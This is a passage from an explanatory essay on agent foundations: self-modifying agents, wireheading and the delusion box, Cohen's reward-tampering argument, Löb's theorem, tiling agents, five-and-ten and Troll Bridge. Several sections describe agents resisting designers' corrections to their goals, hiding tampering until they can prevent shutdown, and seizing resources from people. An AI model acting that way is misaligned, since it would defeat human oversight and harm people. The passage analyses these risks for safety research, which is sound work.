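- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

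Here h′ is the history after the action and the next percept, E is the average over possible next percepts, and γ is the discount factor. V is the value of continuing with the policy in its brackets. π is the policy the agent is now assessing, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action replaces it with.

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step. Ignorant and realistic agents score every step with the utility function they have now. An ignorant agent expects to keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself, while a realistic agent expects to follow the modified policy.

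#### A two-step example

Suppose the letter-sorting robot works for two steps, with no discounting. Its utility function u gives 0.8 to a step spent sorting, since some letters are illegible, and 0 to a step spent idle. In the first step, the robot sorts and, in the same action, either keeps u or replaces it with u′, which gives every history a 1. A robot with u′ has no reason to prefer sorting to idling, and we'll suppose it idles.

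| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of switching to u′ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | switch |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | keep |

The hedonistic agent assigns the idle step maximum utility because it judges that step by u′, the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges by u but wrongly expects to keep sorting. The realistic agent also judges by u, and it foresees that it will be idle.

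#### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing u′ is optimal after every history, whatever the agent does in the world at the same time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy has a value of 10, the highest possible. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policy, so better self-prediction wouldn't help. After the switch, the agent might not care whether anybody turned it off, or it might care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues don't work out when each would happen.

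Everitt and colleagues' theorem about ignorant agents assumes modification-independence, meaning that utilities, beliefs and policies depend on events in the world but not on the record of past modifications. Two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some step then have the same value. An ignorant agent may therefore make a disastrous modification at any time, because it values the policy the same with or without that modification. They expect agents with a Cartesian design to be ignorant in this way. AIXI is an example because it plans as if it will remain undamaged, the same assumption that the anvil argument relies on.

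The theorem about realistic agents assumes that beliefs and the initial utility function u₁ are modification-independent, and that the initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula. Under these assumptions, every action the agent later takes is as good by u₁ as the one its initial policy would have taken, even if its policy has changed. The proof goes step by step. If the present policy chooses optimally, the agent won't choose a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept, because the agent gives every percept some probability and such a successor therefore has a strictly lower expected value than the initial policy. Any successor it does choose must also act optimally, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

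The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. It also permits harmless changes, so a realistic agent might switch to u′ if the robot would still sort with it. Some permitted changes could be useful, such as a rewrite that makes the code faster.

Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

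### When a realistic agent would change its goals

The modification-independence assumption rules out environments that respond to the agent's code. Soares's trader Omega, who inspects Rob's memory before making a deal, violates it, as would any person who could read an agent's goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change its utility function to help it bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. This would work only if others could observe at least part of the function.

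Suppose a neighbour will help a robot today if the robot will return the favour tomorrow. By the robot's utility function, the help is worth 10 and returning the favour is worth −3. Once helped, the robot would have no reason to return the favour, and the neighbour refuses because he can see this. If the robot first adopts a utility function that values keeping promises, it gets the help and returns the favour, for a total of 7 by its original utility function. A realistic agent would make the change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumptions exclude such a neighbour, but it does limit Omohundro's argument, because it shows that an agent can have good reasons, by its present goals, to acquire different ones.

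Goal preservation can also be a problem for the designers. If they tried to correct a mistake in u₁, a realistic agent would resist, because the correction would make the future worse according to u₁. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn its utility function over time may prefer to stop learning to keep its current one. A realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since random exploration usually lowers expected utility. That would undermine guarantees such as AIQI's, which depend on the agent exploring forever.

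The theorem also does not cover the percepts that a utility function takes as input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1. A realistic agent would refuse to type it, because it would then play worse chess. But if its utility is the reward it receives, the theorem does not rule out that it would alter the program that reports who has won.

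### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment, using a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent gets the highest possible reward from then on, but in return it becomes a "simpleton", a program that takes the same default action forever.

An agent that maximizes reward should accept the offer to become a simpleton if it believes the offer is genuine. Suppose it has 100 steps left and could earn 0.6 per step by declining, or 60 in all. As a simpleton it would get 1 per step, or 100 in all. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out the danger that the agent is wrong about the offer, because once it has accepted, it can no longer do anything about the mistake. If a false offer would leave it earning only 0.1 per step, the agent should accept if it is at least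 56% sure that the offer is genuine.

Realistic valuation does not prevent this. The agent's current utility function counts rewards, so it assigns a higher value to the simpleton's future. The agent keeps its goal and gives up only its ability to act, which it no longer needs.

Orseau and Ring also considered agents that seek to reach a goal, predict correctly or gain knowledge. The same comparison determines whether each should accept the bargain. A goal-seeking agent should accept if doing so would achieve its goal sooner than its own actions would. A prediction-seeking agent should accept if it can count on its predictions coming true afterwards. A knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to accept, because a program that always does the same thing can't run experiments. It should accept only if the environment will supply more information than the agent could have found for itself.

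Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, analyses a different payment: the agent gets a new utility function that rates everything as perfect. She compares three agents:

- Agent 1 judges by its current utility function and acts as if it would always have it.
- Agent 2 scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- Agent 3 scores the whole history by the utility function it will have at the end.

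Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if it would gain more from perfect scores later than it gives up now. Agent 1 has a different weakness. It prepares for opportunities it predictably won't take. A commenter illustrated this with a game of two choices between A and B. The agent's utility function gives 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. After the first choice, another program changes the function so that AB is worth 10 and AA is worth −1. Agent 1 picks A, expecting to pick A again. But by then it prefers B, so it ends with AB, the worst result by its original utility function. An agent that foresaw the change would start with B and end with BB.

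Heinisch preferred Agent 2 and invited readers to find its flaws. Another commenter proposed a fourth agent, which predicts its later choices using its later utility functions but judges the results by its current function. That agent turns down Heinisch's version of the gambit. In Everitt and colleagues' later terms, Agent 1 is ignorant, Agent 2 is hedonistic and the commenter's agent is realistic.

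### The delusion box

An agent might take control of its reward signal without anyone offering it a bargain. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and its senses that it can program to change what it perceives. The box initially leaves everything unaltered, but the agent can reprogram it with every action. The box represents any shortcut by which a capable agent might control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that issues its rewards. People in the field often call this wireheading. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

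The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step and leaves its other observations unchanged. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes perfect rewards if the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 71% if r is 0.6.

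The goal-seeking agent has a utility function that depends on its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the real task takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, the agent will use the box when p is above 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent fills its observations with a pattern it can easily predict. Both agents stop observing the real world as a result.

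The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show, so it reveals nothing new about the environment. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal knowledge-seeking agent that knows its true environment won't use the box consistently. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The agent does behave as its designers specified, but they gave it only curiosity, so it has no particular reason to do anything useful or to avoid harmful experiments.

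Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results without fully proving them. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to consider using the box, but AIXI isn't guaranteed to explore that much.

#### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In a second set of cases, the environment can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau compare their agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In one simple case, the environment can turn the reinforcement-learning agent into a simpleton that makes the box show a reward of 0. The original agent can always make the box show 1, so it gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact. Its utility function is therefore the same as the survival agent's, and the two agents have the same best policy.

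The same kind of agent would accept the Simpleton Gambit, where becoming a simpleton brings perfect rewards instead of ending them, as it does here. The agent values its own code only as a means of getting reward.

The other agents have to balance survival against their use of the box. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then delude itself long enough to reach its goal. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs information about the world to stay safe, but new information brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code so that it can keep learning, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent, because it learns nothing just by staying intact.

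### Why past rewards don't reveal their source

The delusion box argument starts with an agent that already believes it can control its inputs. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would reach this belief by itself and act on it. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

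Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The magic box is always right, so the designers don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways:

- **The distal model:** the reward is the number on the box, which is a fact about the world.
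- **The proximal model:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

As long as nobody has blocked or altered the camera's view, these numbers have always matched. Both models assign the same probability to every reward so far, so even a million more days of normal operation would not favour the model the designers intended.

The agent can test the two models by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The distal model predicts that the reward will still match the box, while the proximal model predicts that it will match the card. The computer passes on whatever the camera sees, so the reward matches the card, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent aims to control what the camera sees.

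#### The six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion that an advanced agent would run such an experiment and then seize control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
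4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent might gain.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for securing control over its reward would probably work.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 10%. Making a card marked "1" takes one cycle, in which the agent gives up a reward of 0.6. If the proximal model is correct, the card will add 0.4 to the reward in every later cycle. With 1,000 cycles left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40, so the experiment is clearly worthwhile. With five cycles left, the expected gain is only 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 given up. If the proximal model had a probability of one in a billion, the experiment wouldn't be worthwhile even with 1,000 cycles left.

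If the agent put a card in front of a camera, somebody would soon remove the card and turn the agent off. Cohen therefore expects an agent with a long horizon to avoid obvious tampering until it can prevent people from interfering. It might then keep adding defences almost without limit. Cutting the chance of permanently losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million would be worth up to 0.9 in expected reward over a million cycles, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to save energy for anybody else. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the result as competition for resources such as energy, which could leave people with none for growing food.

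### Which assumptions might fail?

Cohen accepts that his third assumption fails for a chess program. The model "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a proximal model, in which a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and gives a reward when a certain signal arrives. If the proximal model needs 30 more bits, a universal prior makes it about a billion times less likely. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model needs few extra bits.

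The interviewers suggested that designers could teach the agent that the card doesn't count by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent to ignore those rewards. Cohen replied that this instruction also has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which is only slightly longer and still fits all the data. He thought that many such additions might make the proximal model too complicated to matter, and he wanted people to investigate this. The additions would have to add a lot of bits to the proximal model without also making the distal model more complicated.

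The fourth assumption fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about the next few rewards, as the five-cycle example shows. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and thinks it might be safe for that reason. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy that assumption, unless somebody deliberately designs them not to.

One interviewer asked why an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets wouldn't change its own code instead, which sounds easier. Cohen answered that even if the reward were just a number in a memory cell, people could shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would also have to secure the computer. This seems right for an agent that values rewards in the distant future, but a myopic agent could alter the memory cell and have no reason to do more.

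The fifth and sixth assumptions are about the world and the agent's opponents. The interviewer pointed out that large, well-organized groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He was more doubtful about using other advanced agents as guards, since they would also seize their rewards if they could. One very capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. An agent rewarded for thwarting another might refuse, but Cohen considered such a standoff unstable because any small advantage could decide it. His reply assumes that all the guards are reward maximizers with long horizons, so it doesn't show that other kinds of guards would accept the offer.

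Alex Turner has raised a more basic objection, that reward shapes a system during training without becoming its goal. This objection applies to trained models but not to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

AIXI also satisfies Cohen's second assumption by definition, and its hypotheses include both models if programs can compute them. Whether it satisfies the third assumption depends on the choice of universal machine. A dogmatic prior could keep AIXI from ever covering the camera, and even with an ordinary prior it might stop exploring too early. Cohen's argument therefore makes it likely that AIXI would seize its reward in a rich environment with a long horizon, but doesn't prove this for every version of AIXI.

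### Reward and the state of the world

An agent could instead maximize a utility function over states of the world. Suppose the agent with the magic box can either do useful work, which raises the number on the box from 0.6 to 0.7, or hold up the card marked "1". A reward maximizer that accepts the proximal model values the card at 1 and the work at 0.7, so it holds up the card. An agent that cares about the number on the box itself values the card at 0.6 and the work at 0.7, so it does the work. If neither could reach the camera, both would do the work, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour.

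*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* traces the difference to the fact that AIXI can optimize only the input it receives, and proposes a version with a utility function. But a utility function doesn't solve the problem if it depends only on observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a function and still used the delusion box. Heinisch notes that any reward system can be written as a utility function by setting utility equal to the reward. To solve the problem, the function has to refer to things outside the agent's senses, such as the box or the people whose lives it measures.

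In Hibbard's approach, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history, including its own actions, and then calculates utility from the model. The agent knows that it put the card in front of the camera, so if its model is accurate, it will conclude that the box still shows 0.6. Covering the camera would also make it harder to find out what the box shows, so the agent has a reason to leave the view clear. But Cohen points out that even an agent that cared only about the true number on the box might seek power to make sure that nothing went wrong.

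Designers also have to write the utility function. Heinisch considers this strictly harder than setting up a reward, because they must describe in advance the patterns in the universe that they value. A commenter on her essay objected that the agent can still judge only from its sensory data whether it has achieved real or merely apparent utility. Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will run into simpler problems first, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

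## What would a proof-based agent or a logical inductor choose?

A proof-based agent, which acts only on what it can prove, cannot approve a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own. It may also reject the better of two options because of a correct proof about that option, which it never takes. A logical inductor works with probabilities, so it can come to trust its own future beliefs. But an agent that relies on those probabilities can also settle on the worse option, and making it try both doesn't always prevent this.

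### Löb's theorem

Both of the proof-based agent's problems come from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any theory that includes enough arithmetic, and the usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so PA can express the claim that a sentence P has a proof in PA. Logicians write this claim as □P. Löb's theorem is:

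If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Most people who use PA believe that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then P is true", or □ψ → P. Suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → P, because the two are equivalent.
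2. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that PA can describe.
3. So if PA proves ψ, it proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □P.
4. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives a proof of □ψ → P.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By steps 1 and 2, it then proves P.

If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

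### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent would approve building agents very similar to itself. They called an agent that would do so a tiling agent, because its design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if PA proves b → G, where G means that the world meets the agent's goal. The agent is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's future actions, because a successor is most useful when it finds actions that its builder couldn't. The agent does know that the successor will have a proof of b → G for any action b it takes. To conclude that these actions will in fact lead to G, it needs

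□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions that the agent could already have proved to be good. The agent therefore can't give its successor general approval. This is the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Suppose we add to PA the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. An agent using the stronger theory can approve a successor that uses plain PA. If we add ten such assumptions, each stating that whatever the theory before it proves is true, the agent can start a line of ten successors, each with a weaker theory than its predecessor. The tenth uses plain PA and can't approve another PA agent.

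The same difficulty arises when an agent rewrites its own code. The mathematician Nik Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next. According to Weaver, no agent in either sequence falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But these justifications cover only the successors in the sequence. Weaver also suggests limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, though the machine then can't improve the protected parts.

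One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three rules that lead to Löb's theorem when sentences can refer to themselves. Applied to belief, the rules say that an agent believes whatever it can prove, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include these rules and also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, so they become inconsistent when self-reference is allowed. The paper presents two logics that avoid the problem, but any such logic has to weaken at least one rule that looks reasonable by itself.

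A more practical approach is to check each change separately. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a self-modifying system should have to supply a proof with every modification. A related project, described in material from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to build self-reference into HOL, a program for checking proofs. Its researchers thought useful self-reference was possible in practice despite Gödel's theorems, but they ran into "lots of practical snags".

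*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies such checks as gates, which are programs that accept or reject proposed updates. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The counterexample is an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. A gate that requires proofs accepts no bad updates if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

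A time limit on tests blocks the self-referential update, because an update that has to run the whole gate can't finish in time. But the gate then doesn't count successes that take longer than the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each replace slow successes with fewer fast ones. With ten tasks, five accepted updates raise the number the system completes within the limit from 0 to 5, but lower the total it completes from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

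Hibbard questioned whether agents should depend on proofs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that recent successes in AI had come from statistical learning rather than logic. He also considered a proof about the physical world no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation, because the proof depends on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is reliable. His argument is a good reason not to expect advanced AI to be a pure theorem prover, but it doesn't help a statistical reasoner decide when to trust a successor smarter than itself.

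### Is AIXI any use for studying self-improvement?

Soares thinks AIXI is of no use for studying self-improvement. An AI that rapidly improved itself would have to acquire computing resources and change its own design while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI's formula can't represent such changes. In the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, he argued that AIXItl, which plans as if it will stay undamaged, "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect its code from a cosmic ray. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't pay for a faster processor. Soares accepted that someone might train a useful variant with access to its own program, but he thought this was a backward way to study self-improvement when researchers could use a simple model designed for it.

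Wyeth concedes that the original AIXI does not model self-improving AI, but he thinks embedded variants could. One example might be the recomputing version of AIXI, which may seek more computing power as protection against tampering. Wyeth also doubts that safe self-improvement is the main difficulty in AI safety. He thinks building even one slightly superhuman agent with human values would be a great advance, and he regards its later improvement as a separate problem.

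The two therefore agree about AIXI but differ over whether its variants are worth studying for this purpose. Soares has the better case so far, because no theorem describes how an embedded variant would design a successor. But a theorem about a simple proof-based agent may not apply to an agent that learns from experience.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

A logical inductor's main guarantees hold only in the limit, so its prices on any given day may be badly wrong. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can earn only a finite amount in a million days.

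One of these guarantees is a form of self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the inductor's current probability for a sentence is clearly between 60% and 70%, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that it is in that range. If it is clearly outside the range, the inductor assigns that statement a probability close to 0. Both errors shrink to zero over time.

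The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability it gives to sentence φ on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, roughly,

Pₙ(φ is true and P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≥ p · Pₙ(P_f(n)(φ) > p)

for any probability p, with an error that vanishes as n grows. For example, suppose the inductor thinks there is a 50% chance that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to both things being true, that its later probability is above 0.9 and that φ holds. In other words, it expects its later self to be right at least 90% of the time in such cases.

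The exact theorem blurs the threshold, so a later probability just above p counts only in part. Without the blur, a sentence stating that its own later probability will be at most p could break the rule. The sentence would be false whenever its later probability exceeded p, so the left side of the inequality would be zero.

A logical inductor's self-trust is much closer to what an agent needs to trust a successor than anything Peano arithmetic can prove about itself. The inductor trusts conclusions it hasn't reached yet, including those based on evidence rather than proof. But self-trust concerns beliefs, and an agent that acts on those beliefs also needs a way to compare the action it will take with the ones it won't.

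### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. Suppose the agent knows its own code and searches for a proof that taking $5 brings more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

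1. Suppose PA proves S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if PA proves S, S is true. PA can carry out this argument, since it can describe the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

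People in the field call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and S is true, but S is true only because the agent acts on it.

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. PA can also prove that taking $10 brings $10. Combined with S, this would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. PA would have proved something false about the agent, which can't happen if PA is sound. So the agent never finds a spurious proof, and it takes the $10.

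#### With a logical inductor

An agent can instead compare its conditional expectations, which are the amounts it expects to get if it takes the $5 and if it takes the $10. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability that both occur (their joint probability) divided by the probability of the action. If the agent almost never takes the $10, both of these numbers are close to zero for that action, and tiny errors can change the ratio completely. If the probability of taking the $10 is 0.0001, a change of 0.0001 in the joint probability can move the conditional probability from 0 to 1.

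In 2017, Scott Garrabrant showed how this can go wrong forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes $5 and nothing if it takes $10. Each bet is refunded if its condition doesn't come true. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is refunded, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, and the agent takes the $5 every time. This can happen without the trader intending to manipulate the agent, though a later section considers traders that might manipulate an inductor on purpose.

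In a case this simple, it would help to use an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything PA has proved so far, since PA easily proves that taking $10 brings $10. Where such proofs are unavailable, the usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below some small number ε. Bets about the $10 are then sometimes settled instead of refunded, so false ones lose money and the agent learns to take the $10 almost always. But it still takes the $5 up to a fraction ε of the time, and in a more dangerous setting a single exploratory action could be disastrous.

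### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent take an action for a reason other than its expected result. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which acting for such a reason leads to a worse outcome. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version in which one action yields 5 for certain, while the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Abram Demski retells the problem as a story in *Troll Bridge*.

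An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10 and staying off the bridge 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth 10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

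1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have proved that crossing is worth 10.
3. PA can also verify that the agent crosses, by working through the agent's program. It therefore proves that the agent gets both 10 and −10, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can carry out this argument too, so by Löb's theorem it proves B, and the agent stays off the bridge.

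In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, not to its decision. An agent that needs proof can't be sure that the bridge is safe, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it should conclude only that it doesn't know.

#### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities should do better. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. Demski considers an agent that gives probability 1 to everything provable and follows a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise, it crosses only if crossing has the higher expected value. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

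Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make that conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and the agent refuses to cross. It would refuse however small the loss from an explosion, giving up a likely gain of 10 to avoid losing even 0.000001.

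#### An agent that explores

The agent can't learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it at random now and then. Exploration also counts as a bad reason to cross, so in this version the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only to explore or because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in both cases. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore again prove that crossing leads to −10.

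Demski reports that an agent with a logical inductor also ends up refusing to cross, although he omits the proof. This agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop once it notices the Löbian argument. Past experience doesn't prevent this, because the argument explains why the explosions occur exactly when the agent explores.

A simple reinforcement-learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs might also fail to learn to cross, since the bridge would blow up every time it crossed to explore. But if it began with enough confidence in the bridge, it would cross on purpose and get 10 every time. The logical agent refuses to cross no matter how optimistic it is at first.

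### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. An agent that finds a proof that it will take some action can either comply, which exposes it to spurious proofs, or be willing to do something else, which exposes it to Troll Bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs much more common, so he doesn't think we can simply drop the chicken rule.

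A reader of Demski's essay thought the agent's reasoning was sane. Informally, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up and that it should not cross.

Demski agreed with this summary but not that the reasoning was clearly sane. A chess player considering a move shouldn't reason that only a mad player would make it, and that the rest of their game would therefore go badly. They could end up avoiding a good move only because it looked mad, even though it looked mad only because they avoided it. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, although its actions can't affect whether PA is consistent.

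He compares the agent to someone in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because choosing to smoke would be bad news about the lesion. In the same way, the agent on the bank treats crossing as bad news about its own logic.

Giving up a likely 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001 looks like a clear mistake, even though the refusal follows from the agent's rules, as the reader argued, and the agent's belief about crossing is never shown to be false. The agent makes this mistake because, under its rules, it evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows and deducing what follows.

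In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes two easy solutions to the Troll Bridge problem. One is to let the agent's beliefs depart slightly from what it can prove. The other is to use causal decision theory, broadly defined as any theory with a separate account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Such an agent could hold the consistency of PA fixed while it imagined crossing. But somebody has to supply that account, and Demski wanted a solution that fully respected logic. He accepts that agents will rarely meet trolls but uses the problem to test theories of choice.

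### Agents that others can predict

Garrabrant found that exploration also fails when the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's action. Suppose an agent takes either $5 or $10, and also receives $100 times the probability that its own logical inductor assigns to its taking the $5. It would average about $104 if it took the $5 on 99% of occasions, but only about $11 if it took the $10 that often.

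The agent converges on the second policy. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same on exploratory rounds as on any other. From those rounds, the agent learns that taking the $10 always brings $5 more than taking the $5. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful player that tries to imitate it. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues could cooperate with a copy because they treated their own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, but exploration removes that evidence.

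Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when the agent knows something that a predictor doesn't. Before each choice, the agent learns a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 provided that a very powerful predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1, which averages $57.50. But an agent that sees a 0 gains nothing by taking the $5, and an agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. The agent therefore takes the $10 every time and averages $10. Poker players face a similar problem, since a player who bets only on good hands reveals when they have one.

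An agent like this would want to commit to the better policy before it saw the bit, so it has a reason to rewrite its decision rule. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that reason. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to at the start, given its starting beliefs. But a logical inductor's starting beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy that is best according to those beliefs may be terrible.

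### Trust without proof

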